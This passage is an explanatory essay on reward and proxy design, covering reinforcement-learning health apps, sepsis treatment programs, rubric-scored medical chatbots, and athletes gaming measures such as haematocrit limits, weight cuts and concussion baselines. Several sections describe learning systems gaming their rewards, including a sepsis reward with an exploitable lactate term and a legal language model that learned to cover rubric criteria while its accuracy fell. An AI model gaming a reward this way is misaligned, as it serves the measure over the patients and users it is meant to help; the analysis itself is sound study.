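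In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked whether the algorithm had learned anything about its users in a later trial with 91 people. They ran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the users, in which prompts had no effect. In the real data, the algorithm consistently favoured sending prompts for 17 of the 63 users with enough data, a higher number than in any of the simulations. It also seemed to have learned that prompts work better in some places than others. It appeared to use how often people opened the app as well, but that could have been chance. These results are good evidence that the algorithm learned about its reward, which is still the half-hour step count.

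### Do the extra steps last?

In the first trial, a suggestion raised the 30-minute step count by about 14 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 per cent fewer steps to 31 per cent more. Such gains may not add up to a lasting habit. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) still described the effect of prompts on daily steps in the sixth week, through the 30-minute count, as unexplored.

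The most useful comparison is VALENTINE (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*), a trial that some of the HeartSteps researchers helped to run. The trial gave smartwatches to 220 heart patients and randomly assigned half of them to an app with tailored text messages. For that half, the app also randomized, four times a day, whether to send a message about activity. No algorithm learned from the results, so the trial tests the proxy on its own.

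| Outcome | Apple Watch users | Fitbit users |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the hour after a message, first 30 days | 10% more (−1% to 20%) | 17% more (7% to 28%) |
| Daily steps at six months, compared with controls | 69 more (−879 to 1,017) | 958 fewer (−2,207 to 290) |
| Distance walked in six minutes, at six months | 31 m more (−8 to 70) | 7 m less (−63 to 48) |

*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the hourly figures. A program rewarded for activity in the hour after a message would have scored the Fitbit group higher than the Apple Watch group. Six months later, neither group showed a clear gain over the controls. Among Apple Watch users, the early effect fell to about 1 per cent between days 31 and 120, though HCPLive (2024) reports that it then partly recovered, to 6 per cent.

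These results do not show that the messages backfired. Fitbit users averaged about 7,000 steps a day and received about one activity message a day. A 17 per cent gain in a typical waking hour's steps is about 75 steps. Even if all those steps were extra, the daily total would rise by only 1 per cent, far too little for this trial to detect. More patients dropped out than the researchers had planned for, and the controls also had smartwatches, which may have made them more active. The simplest interpretation is that a statistically convincing gain in the proxy can be very small on the scale that matters to a patient.

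### A longer window in the PEARL trial

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report the largest test so far, published in November 2026. Their trial, PEARL, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. One group received no nudges. Three groups got one a day, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire, or by a learning algorithm. The algorithm's reward was:

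reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the nudge − usual steps) / usual steps

Counting steps over a 24-hour window removes most of the incentive to move a walk from evening to noon. Dividing by the user's usual step count gives less active users a larger reward for the same increase, much as the logarithm does. An extra 500 steps adds 0.25 to the reward for someone who normally walks 2,000 steps and 0.07 for someone who normally walks 7,500.

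| Extra daily steps with the learning algorithm, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, only the difference between the algorithm and no nudges was significant. The evidence that nudging with this algorithm works better than not nudging is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that learning works better than choosing messages at random was weaker by the end. In a separate model of the daily data, the algorithm's advantage did not decline significantly, so the drop between months may be noise.

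The analysis includes only the 7,711 people (57 per cent) who met the entry criteria and kept recording steps, so it leaves out anyone who got annoyed by the nudges and stopped wearing their Fitbit. The algorithm also could not have reduced that annoyance by skipping nudges, because the design required one every day. The gain of 210 steps is less than 4 per cent of the participants' starting average. Lee and colleagues argue that gains of this size could matter across a large population if they last, but two months of data cannot establish whether they do.

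### Rewarding how people feel about exercise

The HeartSteps team has since changed the target. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three possible rewards for the app: later steps, feelings about physical activity, and engagement with the app. Engagement would be the easiest to raise without any benefit to health, since a user can open an app every hour without exercising.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month trial called ADAPT, in which the reward is based on how participants feel about being active. The 75 participants assigned to the algorithm will answer questions about this each week. The researchers reason that people who come to like exercise are more likely to keep it up. A prompt that led to a grudging walk would earn no reward unless the walk improved how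 the person felt about walking.

However, a weekly score gives the algorithm much less information. The app makes 12 decisions a week and gets only one score, which participants sometimes don't supply. When the full questionnaire is missing, the algorithm estimates the score from a shorter one and from other signs, including the number of steps in the four hours after a decision. Steps can therefore still affect the reward through the estimate.

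Liu and colleagues also considered adding a weekly bonus for how useful participants seem to find the app. A bonus like this could easily become a new target, so they use a form called *potential-based shaping*, which pays only for changes:

reward = estimated feelings next week + γ × usefulness next week − usefulness this week

Over many weeks the usefulness terms cancel, except for a starting value that the algorithm cannot affect, because each week's score is added once and then subtracted. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus in this form leaves the best policy unchanged when the task goes on indefinitely. The bonus speeds up learning without giving the algorithm anything new to exploit. A 36-week trial ends, however, so a little of the final score remains.

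*Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes steps from the reward. Its method treats the pattern of daily steps over a period as the action and looks for patterns associated with a lower risk of heart and metabolic disease. This proxy is closer to health, but the method learns from observational records, where people may walk less because they are already ill.

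### Oralytics and the price of a message

Oralytics is an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. It decides twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing times, whether to send a message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session, which a sensor in the toothbrush measures, as:

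quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

The cap stops the program from encouraging people to brush for ten minutes, but the program still rewards a third minute when dentists recommend two. The formula doesn't account for where people brush, so someone who brushes the same few front teeth for three minutes gets a full score. The designers considered scoring how evenly people cover the mouth, but the brush recorded this in only about 82 per cent of sessions.

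The learning algorithm is simple and optimizes only for the next session, because each user supplies too little data for a more complex one. On its own, it would not account for fatigue, so Trella and colleagues train it on a *surrogate reward*, the quality score minus a penalty. The penalty applies only when the app sends a message, and it depends on the past week.

| User's past week | Cost of another message |
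|---|---|
| Messages at no more than about half of the decision times | 0 |
| Messages at more than half, and the user brushes well | 100 |
| Messages at more than 80 per cent, and the user brushes poorly | 100 |
| Messages at more than 80 per cent, and the user brushes well | 200 |

"Brushes well" means a weighted average quality above 111, and recent sessions and messages count for more than older ones. The penalties are in the same units as the brushing score, so a message in the third row has to add 100 seconds of brushing to offset its penalty. The penalty in the last row is larger than the score for a perfect session. But the penalties start abruptly, and a poor brusher can get messages at 79 per cent of decision times without triggering one, so the penalty does not discourage the program from sending messages that often.

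The researchers chose the two weights of 100 by testing a grid of values in a simulator. They judged each pair by brushing quality alone, excluding the penalty, which avoids the circularity of the sprint study's count of fatigue events. The program with no penalty did worst in every version of the simulator. The best weights varied with how severely fatigue reduced the effect of messages, and the researchers chose values in the middle.

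This result was close to guaranteed. The researchers built the simulator from the brushing records of 13 people who had not received any messages, so they had to assume how people would respond. They made simulated users lose interest under the same conditions and thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulation shows that the cost works if people tire of messages as the designers expect, but it can't show whether real users tire of them that way.

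The team then used Oralytics in a clinical trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) examines the algorithm's design by rerunning it on resampled data, and reports that the next phase will be a randomised controlled trial. The first deployment could therefore show that the algorithm ran and learned, but not that it made people's teeth healthier.

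### Sepsis: survival alone, or survival and blood tests

In intensive care, the reward can be based directly on the intended outcome, survival, because hospitals record deaths. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses.

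Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a program on hospital records to choose fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The program gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

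This reward has few gaps, although it is the same for a patient who walks out of hospital and one who leaves on dialysis. Its weakness is that the program receives it only once, after as many as 18 decisions over three days. A patient can survive despite a bad dose or die after a good one, so the program needs data from a great many patients to learn which doses helped.

An earlier program by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), added a reward at every step. It used lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24:

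step reward = −0.125 × rise in SOFA − 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

The reward also subtracts 0.025 when the SOFA score is above zero and doesn't change. At the end, it adds 15 points if the patient survives and subtracts 15 if the patient dies. Because tanh levels off, no single change in lactate can count for more than 2 points.

The reward weights lactate far more heavily than organ failure. A fall of 1 unit in lactate adds about 1.5 to the reward, as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA. The SOFA score also depends on the treatment itself. A patient with low blood pressure scores 1 for circulation, and the same patient on noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, scores at least 3. Starting the drug therefore immediately reduces the reward by at least 0.25, even if the patient needs it.

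Because the reward levels off for large changes in lactate, the program can gain points when a patient's lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The program loses 2 points for the jump and gains 6.1 for the falls. The net gain of about 4 points is more than a quarter of what it gets for saving the patient's life. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this because, apart from discounting, gains and losses cancel when the patient returns to the same state. The calculation shows that the formula contains this incentive, but not that the program ever followed it.

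Doctors give the highest doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Unless the state it is given describes severity very well, a program trained on records of their treatment can learn that the drugs are dangerous and withhold them from the people who need them most. A survival reward is as vulnerable to this error as one based on lactate.

Testing a policy on old records is also hard. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn that the results can depend on very few patients, because only those whose treatment resembled the new policy carry much weight. If doctors' choices had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each of ten decisions, only about one patient in a thousand would have received treatment that matched it throughout.

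Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the Artificial Intelligence Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski and colleagues published a fuller explanation of their method the same year. More explanation cannot settle the dispute, because both sides relied on records of treatments that the program did not choose. In the simulated glucose experiments, researchers could at least observe how the learned policy affected the simulated patients.

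### Medical advice and grading rubrics

A chatbot that gives medical advice has no survival record to learn from. Developers have instead begun to use rubrics, lists of things a good answer should and should not contain. The best-known set is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians helped to write criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is:

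score = points earned / total of the positive points available

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward. This training rewards a model for mentioning everything that might be on the scoring rubric. In an invented example, a man asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 10 more for covering four other topics. An answer that does both earns full marks even if the ambulance comes in the ninth paragraph, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" gets half. An answer loses no points for a harmful suggestion that the rubric doesn't list.

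*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on medical questions in this way, and it scored higher on HealthBench than models trained on a single overall rating. The test used different questions and criteria, so the model had not just memorised a list. But HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so a habit of covering every likely criterion would raise both the training reward and the test score. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* learned a similar habit while its accuracy fell. To find out whether the same happens in medicine, researchers would have to measure a different kind of outcome that was not part of the reward, such as doctors' blind judgements of safety or what patients do after reading the advice.

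Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured the second of these in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The study did not compare models trained with and without rubrics, and its models are now old, so it is not direct evidence about rubric training. It does show that a model can score well on its answers without helping the people who consult it make good decisions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients had predicted this gap.

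## How athletes and app users game what is measured

Once a number determines who may race, who gets selected or who gets a discount, people have a reason to change it. They can falsify the data, as a runner does when she lends her watch to a faster teammate. They can also leave the data accurate and change their behaviour to suit the measure, as a wrestler does when he sweats off 4 kg before a weigh-in. Better checks would catch the borrowed watch but not the wrestler, because his weight on the scales is real. Some people also come to pursue a number against their own interest. A tracker user may, for example, run on an injured foot to keep up a streak of active days. She isn't cheating anyone, but her data can mislead a learning system just as badly.

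### The 50 per cent rule in professional cycling

*Haematocrit* is the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells. Red cells carry oxygen, so endurance athletes benefit from having more of them. The hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more, but too many red cells thicken the blood and raise the risk of clots. By the mid-1990s many professional cyclists were injecting EPO. The International Cycling Union (UCI) had banned it in 1991, but no laboratory could detect it.

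In January 1997 the UCI set a limit on haematocrit of 50 per cent for men and 47 per cent for women. A rider above the limit could not race for 15 days. The UCI presented this as a health measure, not a punishment, because a high value did not prove that a rider had used EPO. According to the UCI's *40 years of fighting against doping* (2001), 10 of the first year's 488 tests led to a suspension. *Doping and anti-doping in cycling* reports that team doctors chose the limit by a show of hands.

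A rider with a natural haematocrit of 43 per cent could now use EPO to reach 49 per cent, about 14 per cent more red cells by volume, and still start the race, while a rider whose natural value was 49 could gain almost nothing. Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping*, which covers an independent commission's findings on the sport's doping history, reports that riders saw the limit as permission to dope up to that level.

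Cross-country skiing introduced a similar limit on haemoglobin (the protein in red cells that carries oxygen), and its blood data fit this account well. *Changes in hemoglobin values in elite cross-country skiers from 1987-1999* (2000) reports that after the rule took effect, the highest values fell by 15 grams per litre among men and 42 among women. The rule removed the most dangerous values, but the averages kept rising towards the limit.

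The UCI reports that mean haematocrit in cycling fell from 46.1 per cent in its 1996 research at the Tour de Suisse to 44.5 per cent in 2000. This is some evidence that the rule reduced doping overall, but an average can hide riders rising towards the limit. For example, if two heavy users drop from 58 to 50 per cent while two other riders start doping and rise from 43 to 49, the mean still falls by one point.

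Laboratories had a urine test for EPO by 2001, and some riders changed their methods again. The UCI's blood tests also counted *reticulocytes*, which are young red cells. EPO raises their number while a rider is taking it. The number drops if he stops or receives a blood transfusion, because his body then has more red cells than it needs and makes few new ones. Zorzoli's *Blood Monitoring in Anti-Doping Setting* gives the share of the UCI's samples with unusual counts.

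| Reticulocytes as a share of red cells | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5% | 3.4% of samples | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Below 0.4% | 2.1% of samples | 2.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

Average haematocrit had declined since 1997 but began to rise again in 2003, although the testing equipment and procedures had not changed. Zorzoli concludes that a limited number of riders had begun to use EPO well before competitions, or had gone back to transfusions, which no test could detect until August 2004.

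The UCI responded with more limits. One of them, from 2004, combined two measurements:

stimulation index = haemoglobin (grams per litre) − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

A man with haemoglobin of 165 was below the separate haemoglobin limit of 170, but his combined index of haemoglobin and reticulocytes could still exceed its limit of 133. With a normal reticulocyte count of 1 per cent, the index would be 105, but with a count of 0.25 per cent it would be 135. A combined measure is harder to game because lowering one part can raise the total, but its threshold is still known.

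The fixed limit also penalised some riders who had done nothing wrong. *Haemoglobin, haematocrit and red blood cell indices in elite cyclists* examined 523 samples taken from 92 male cyclists between 1978 and 1987, before EPO was on sale, and found that 10.3 per cent had a haematocrit above 50 per cent. Martin, Ashenden and colleagues (1997) recommended a limit of 52 per cent for this reason in *Blood Testing for Professional Cyclists*. The higher limit would have spared more clean riders, but it would also have let dopers raise their haematocrit by another two percentage points.

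In 2009 anti-doping authorities introduced the *athlete biological passport*, which compares an athlete's blood with their own earlier results. *Athlete biological passport*, a 2024 review, explains that fixed limits could not account for influences such as altitude and did not stop athletes from adjusting their doses to stay below them. With the passport, a rider with a natural hematocrit of 43% can no longer rise to 49% unnoticed. But riders could see their own profiles, and Cyclingnews reports that they may have used them to keep their doping small enough to avoid a warning. The commission recommended a delay before riders could see new results.

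Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president when it introduced the 50 per cent rule, defended it in *The Health Tests* (verbruggen.ch) as an interim measure while there was no EPO test. This is a fair defence of the rule as a health limit, since it made the most extreme values rarer. The rule was much weaker as a way to reduce doping, because every rider knew how far he could raise his haematocrit without penalty.

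### Making weight

Combat sports divide athletes into weight classes so that opponents are of similar size. In boxing and mixed martial arts, officials usually weigh fighters 24 to 36 hours before the bout, according to *Getting small to feel big*, a 2025 article on the psychology of weight cutting. A fighter can therefore lose water for the weigh-in and regain much of the weight before the fight. *Rapid Weight Changes and Competitive Outcomes* notes that some athletes weighed again on the day of competition were as much as three classes above their official weight.

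Suppose a 75 kg fighter could compete in a class with a limit of 77 kg. If he instead cuts to 70 kg for the weigh-in and regains 4 kg before the fight, he meets opponents who may weigh only 70 kg. Once those opponents do the same, he loses his size advantage and everyone fights dehydrated. A fighter who then stops cutting faces bigger men, so each has a reason to continue even if they would all be better off stopping.

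Rapid weight loss is common in combat sports. Roklicer, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of rapid weight loss in Olympic style wrestlers*, found that 69 per cent of 229 wrestlers at a World Championship had lost weight to compete. Barley and Harms (2025), in *Rapid Weight Loss Across Combat Sports*, surveyed 256 combat athletes and found that they cut weight rapidly about three times a year on average, and that those at higher levels cut more.

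It is less clear that cutting weight helps combat athletes win. *Rapid Weight Changes and Competitive Outcomes* covered 24 events and found that winners in Muay Thai had cut and regained more weight than losers, but found no such difference in mixed martial arts. The Muay Thai result may partly reflect skill, since better athletes tend to cut more. *Impact of the Magnitude and Duration of Weight Loss Procedures in Combat Sports Athletes* (Illescas-Quiroga, Naderi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 experiments with 363 athletes. Of the eight reports on a rapid loss of 5 to 10 per cent of body weight, three found worse performance, four found no significant harm, and one found an improvement.

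The evidence on injuries is more worrying. *College wrestlers who rapidly cut weight more prone to injury* (2022), from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, describes a study of 67 wrestlers over seven seasons. Each additional per cent of body weight lost was associated with an 11 per cent higher risk of injury in competition, but cutting weight was not associated with winning. *Exploring the Relationships Between Determinants of Musculoskeletal Injuries in Combat Sports*, a study of sambo and judo, found that the odds of injury were 5.59 times higher with rapid weight loss just before competition, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.77 to 17.71. Neither study assigned athletes to cut weight, so other differences between them could explain some of the risk. If cutting weight does explain the Wisconsin results, these wrestlers raised their risk of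 injury to reach a lower weight without improving their chances of winning.

American college wrestling changed its rules after three wrestlers died within two months in 1997 while trying to lose weight. *Weighing in on weight loss* (Halpin, 2000) describes two main reforms. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) moved the weigh-in to an hour before competition. The following season it required each wrestler to set a minimum weight early in the year and stay above it. The NCAA News (1999) adds that officials measured body composition and hydration before the season, so a wrestler could not get a lower minimum by arriving dehydrated.

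Wrestlers at the national championships regained an average of 3.73 kg after the weigh-in in 1992, 2.66 kg in 1998 and 0.66 kg in 1999. Regained weight is itself a proxy for weight cutting, and it can mislead because a wrestler with one hour to eat and drink will regain less than one with a whole night, even if both lost the same amount. The larger fall, between 1998 and 1999, came in the season with minimum weights, which suggests that the later weigh-in was not the only cause.

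Weight cutting has continued under the new rules. In the Wisconsin study, even the uninjured wrestlers lost an average of 5.7 per cent of their weight. *Prevalence and magnitude weight loss among collegiate wrestlers* (Jagim, Dobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 9,638 men from the 2023–24 season. About half competed in the lowest class their minimum weight allowed. They had started the season leaner than the others and still lost more weight. For these wrestlers the safety limit had become a target, as the 50 per cent limit had for cyclists. The other half stayed above their minimum, and even wrestlers who cut to the minimum are safer than they would be without one.

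### Failing a test on purpose

Before the season, many athletes take a computerised test of memory and reaction time, most often ImPACT. After a blow to the head they take it again, and doctors compare the results when deciding whether to let them play. Deliberately doing badly on the first test, known as *sandbagging*, makes an athlete seem to have recovered sooner. In *Navigating uncertainty*, a 2024 interview study of parents, one parent described young athletes who "low ball it on purpose".

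ImPACT has built-in checks for suspicious results, and researchers have tested them by asking people to cheat. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) cites earlier research in which the checks caught 89 per cent of college athletes told to perform poorly. MomsTeam, a website for parents of young athletes, combines that research with Schatz and Glatts's own study and estimates that inspecting the results would identify 70 to 90 per cent of sandbaggers, people who underperform on purpose. In a later Butler University study, covered in Athletic Business's *Report: Concussion Test Susceptible to Cheating*, about half of the sandbaggers went undetected.

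None of these figures shows how many real athletes sandbag. People who sandbag on a researcher's instructions don't risk losing a place on a team, so they may try less hard to avoid detection. Counting suspicious results doesn't give the number either, because honest athletes produce so many of them. Henry Ford Health's *Baseline Concussion Testing Often Reveals Invalid Result* (2018) reports that 56 per cent of 7,897 athletes aged 10 to 21 failed at least one of four validity indicators. They took the test in groups of about 20, so distraction may have contributed. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* examines another possible cause.

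Suppose one athlete in ten sandbags and the indicators catch 80 per cent of them. Of every 100 athletes, 56 would fail an indicator, but only 8 of those would be sandbagging. A coach who accused all 56 would be wrong six times out of seven. It would be fairer to ask them all to retake the test in a quiet room.

Athletes can hide symptoms more easily than they can fake a test. In 2004 the neuropsychologist Michael McCrea and colleagues published a survey of 1,532 American high-school football players. Only about 47 per cent of those who had suffered a concussion that season had reported it. Of those who had not, 41 per cent said they had not wanted to miss games, but 66 per cent said they had not thought the injury was serious. Under-reporting is therefore not always gaming, but a program that relies on reported symptoms would miss the injury either way.

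A low baseline can also mislead a training program. The program for sprinters by Hu and colleagues rewards improvement against each sprinter's own baseline. If a sprinter held back in the opening test, whatever training came next would appear to work very well, and the program would learn to repeat that training.

### A wellness score that decides who plays

Many teams ask players each morning to rate their sleep, soreness and fatigue. Suppose a program combines the answers into a wellness score from 0 to 100 and rests anyone below 50. A tired player who wants to stay in the team has a reason to give answers that bring the score up to 50.

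*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of situation as a game between a *Jury* and a *Contestant*. The Jury chooses a rule for sorting people. The Contestant learns about the rule and can then change the information about himself. He makes the change if the better result is worth more to him than what he gives up to make it. The Jury anticipates such changes and tries to choose the rule that will still sort people correctly by their original information.

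In the wellness example, suppose a player is willing to exaggerate their score by at most 20 points to play. The coach wants to rest everyone whose true score is below 50.

| True score | Report if the limit is 50 | Decision | Report if the limit is 70 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | Rest | 25 | Rest |
| 35 | 50 | Play | 35 | Rest |
| 55 | 55 | Play | 70 | Play |
| 80 | 80 | Play | 80 | Play |

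Raising the limit to 70 sorts all four players correctly, because only those with a true score of at least 50 find it worthwhile to report a score that high. But the player at 55 now has to lie to keep his place, and an honest teammate with the same score would have to rest. The higher limit works only if all players exaggerate when they benefit from it, and by the amount the designer expects.

The number of points by which a player will exaggerate is the benefit of playing divided by the downside of each false point. High stakes increase the benefit. The downside is smaller when data are self-reported or unsupervised, since nobody can check how sore a player's legs feel. If lying has almost no downside, a player at 5 can report 70 as easily as one at 65, and no threshold can separate them. Players who know the threshold also know exactly how much to exaggerate. Nuuttila and colleagues kept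 the rule secret from the runners in their 12-week trial, but over a full season a squad could probably work out such a rule from who gets rested.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for calculating nearly optimal rules when the disincentive to lie has a simple structure, as it does here. Without such structure, the problem can be intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a rule that beats its close alternatives, unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. A team with one wellness score will not run into this limit, but it doesn't know how strong each player's disincentive to lie is.

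A program that learns from players' wellness reports can learn to prescribe harmful sessions, because it uses the reports as evidence of how training affects players. Suppose a hard session adds 12 points to the program's reward through better performance but lowers a player's true wellness by 20 points. If the program subtracts one point of reward for each point of wellness lost, the session is worth −8 and the program should not prescribe it. But if the player fears losing his place and reports a fall of only 5 points, the program calculates a value of +7 and prescribes the session again. More reports from the same player will reduce the program's uncertainty without correcting its estimate, because he understates the fall each time.

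The false reports can also harm honest players. If a program pools everyone's records, its records will show players with a reported score of 50 breaking down after sessions that someone at 50 should tolerate. The program may then start resting players who really are at 50. The model leaves out one benefit of measuring wellness. A player may go to bed earlier to raise her score, which also leaves her better rested.

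### Step goals and leaderboards

Most people who wear a tracker have less to gain from a false number than a professional athlete does. Trackers seem to make people more active on average. In 2022 Ty Ferguson and colleagues combined 39 systematic reviews and estimated a gain of about 1,800 steps a day. The learned nudges in PEARL added only 210 steps, but everyone in that trial already had a Fitbit.

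Payment gives people another reason to meet a target. Mitesh Patel and colleagues published a trial in 2016 in which 281 overweight adults had a goal of 7,000 steps a day for 13 weeks. The control group met the goal on 30 per cent of days. People who earned $1.40 for each day they met it succeeded on 35 per cent of days, which was not a clear improvement. People who received the money in advance and lost $1.40 for each day they missed the goal met it on 45 per cent of days, but their advantage was no longer clear in the 13 weeks after the payments ended.

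Eric Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2016 that cash rewards had a short-lived effect on physical activity. They assigned 800 employees in Singapore to a control group, a Fitbit alone, or a Fitbit with either cash or donations to charity for meeting step goals. After six months, the cash group did 29 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week than the controls. Six months after the payments stopped, the cash group no longer differed clearly from the controls, while the group with only a Fitbit did 37 more minutes a week than the controls. None of the groups showed an improvement in health outcomes.

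A single daily step goal also creates a threshold. If the goal is 7,000 steps, someone at 6,900 can earn the day's money with a walk around the block, someone at 2,000 may give up, and someone who has reached 7,000 earns nothing more by continuing. Paying for each extra step would remove the threshold, but it would also pay for every fake step. In 2019 news outlets reported that shops in China were selling small cradles that rocked a phone so that it counted steps, and that some buyers wanted insurance discounts. A program rewarded for steps would count these users as successes.

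Some people falsify data even when no money is at stake. Strava, an app on which runners and cyclists compete for the fastest time over stretches of road, announced in 2025 that it had removed millions of activities from its leaderboards. Many came from cars or from electric bikes recorded as ordinary ones. A lot of these were probably mistakes, since people easily forget to stop a watch before driving home. Whether deliberate or accidental, such records would mislead a program trained on them, because some would show runners moving very fast with low heart rates.

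Trackers can also change how people feel about exercise. In experiments that Jordan Etkin published in 2016, people who counted their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less, apparently because counting made it feel like work. Rewarding an app for today's steps would favour counting, even if people who enjoy walking less eventually give up walking.

The concern is greater for people prone to compulsive exercise or disordered eating. Courtney Simpson and Suzanne Mazzeo surveyed 493 college students in 2017 and found more symptoms of eating disorders among those who used fitness trackers. The survey cannot show whether trackers cause these symptoms or appeal to people who already have them. A streak counter could make things worse for such a user, because one rest day resets it to zero and she loses more the longer her streak has run. If she trains through a stress fracture to reach day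 200, an app rewarded for active days would score her the same as a healthy user.

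## Proxy gaming in hospitals, schools and AI systems

When employers pay only for the part of a job they can measure, staff may neglect the rest, which is the same problem the streak counter creates. Hospitals and schools keep far larger records than sports clubs, so researchers have been able to estimate how often staff game a measure and what happens to patients and pupils.

### Paying for one task out of two

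Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic model of the problem. Their opening example is paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics warn that teachers will then drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which can happen without any cheating.

The model also fits a running coach. Suppose she divides her week between speed work (t₁ hours) and health work (t₂ hours), such as checking sleep and treating sore tendons. The club can time the runner but cannot measure her health, so it pays a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured speed. The coach chooses her hours to maximise her bonus minus her personal cost of effort:

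αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

As an invented example, let the cost be:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂

The squared terms make long hours tiring, and the t₁t₂ term makes each task harder to fit in as the other takes more time. The last two terms represent the satisfaction she gets from both kinds of work, which is why she does some of each even on a fixed salary. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

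t₁ + ½t₂ = 3 + α

½t₁ + t₂ = 3

By the second condition, every extra hour of speed work takes half an hour from health work.

| Bonus (α) | Speed hours | Health hours | Benefit to the runner if a health hour is worth two speed hours | Benefit if it is worth three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the largest bonus, the coach works 50 per cent longer and the measured result triples, but the runner gains nothing or is worse off.

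Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for cases like this:

best α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on speed and on health. The C terms are second derivatives of the cost, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the health effort lost for each extra unit of speed effort, here one half. r is the coach's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the timing. Noise makes the best bonus smaller because it makes her pay riskier. But even without noise, the best bonus is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 if an hour of health work is worth two hours of speed work. If it is worth three, the best bonus is −½, so the club should pay her less when the runner gets faster.

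The result reverses when health work makes speed work easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and a bonus for speed also encourages health work.

In another version of the model, the worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. Even a small bonus for one task then leads her to put all her effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this case is a fixed wage.

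A fixed wage works because people willingly do some unmeasured work, but a learning program has no such motive. If its reward is the same whatever it does, it has no basis for choosing between sessions, and if its reward covers only speed, it protects the runner's health only as far as that raises speed. The model's other remedies suit learning programs better. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. They also treat restrictions on what a worker may do as a substitute for incentives. A club could apply both ideas by letting a program plan for speed while a doctor on a fixed salary decides when the runner must stop.

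### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

Since December 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 per cent at first and 95 per cent from November 2010. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) report in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that some managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the $140 it received on average for treating one.

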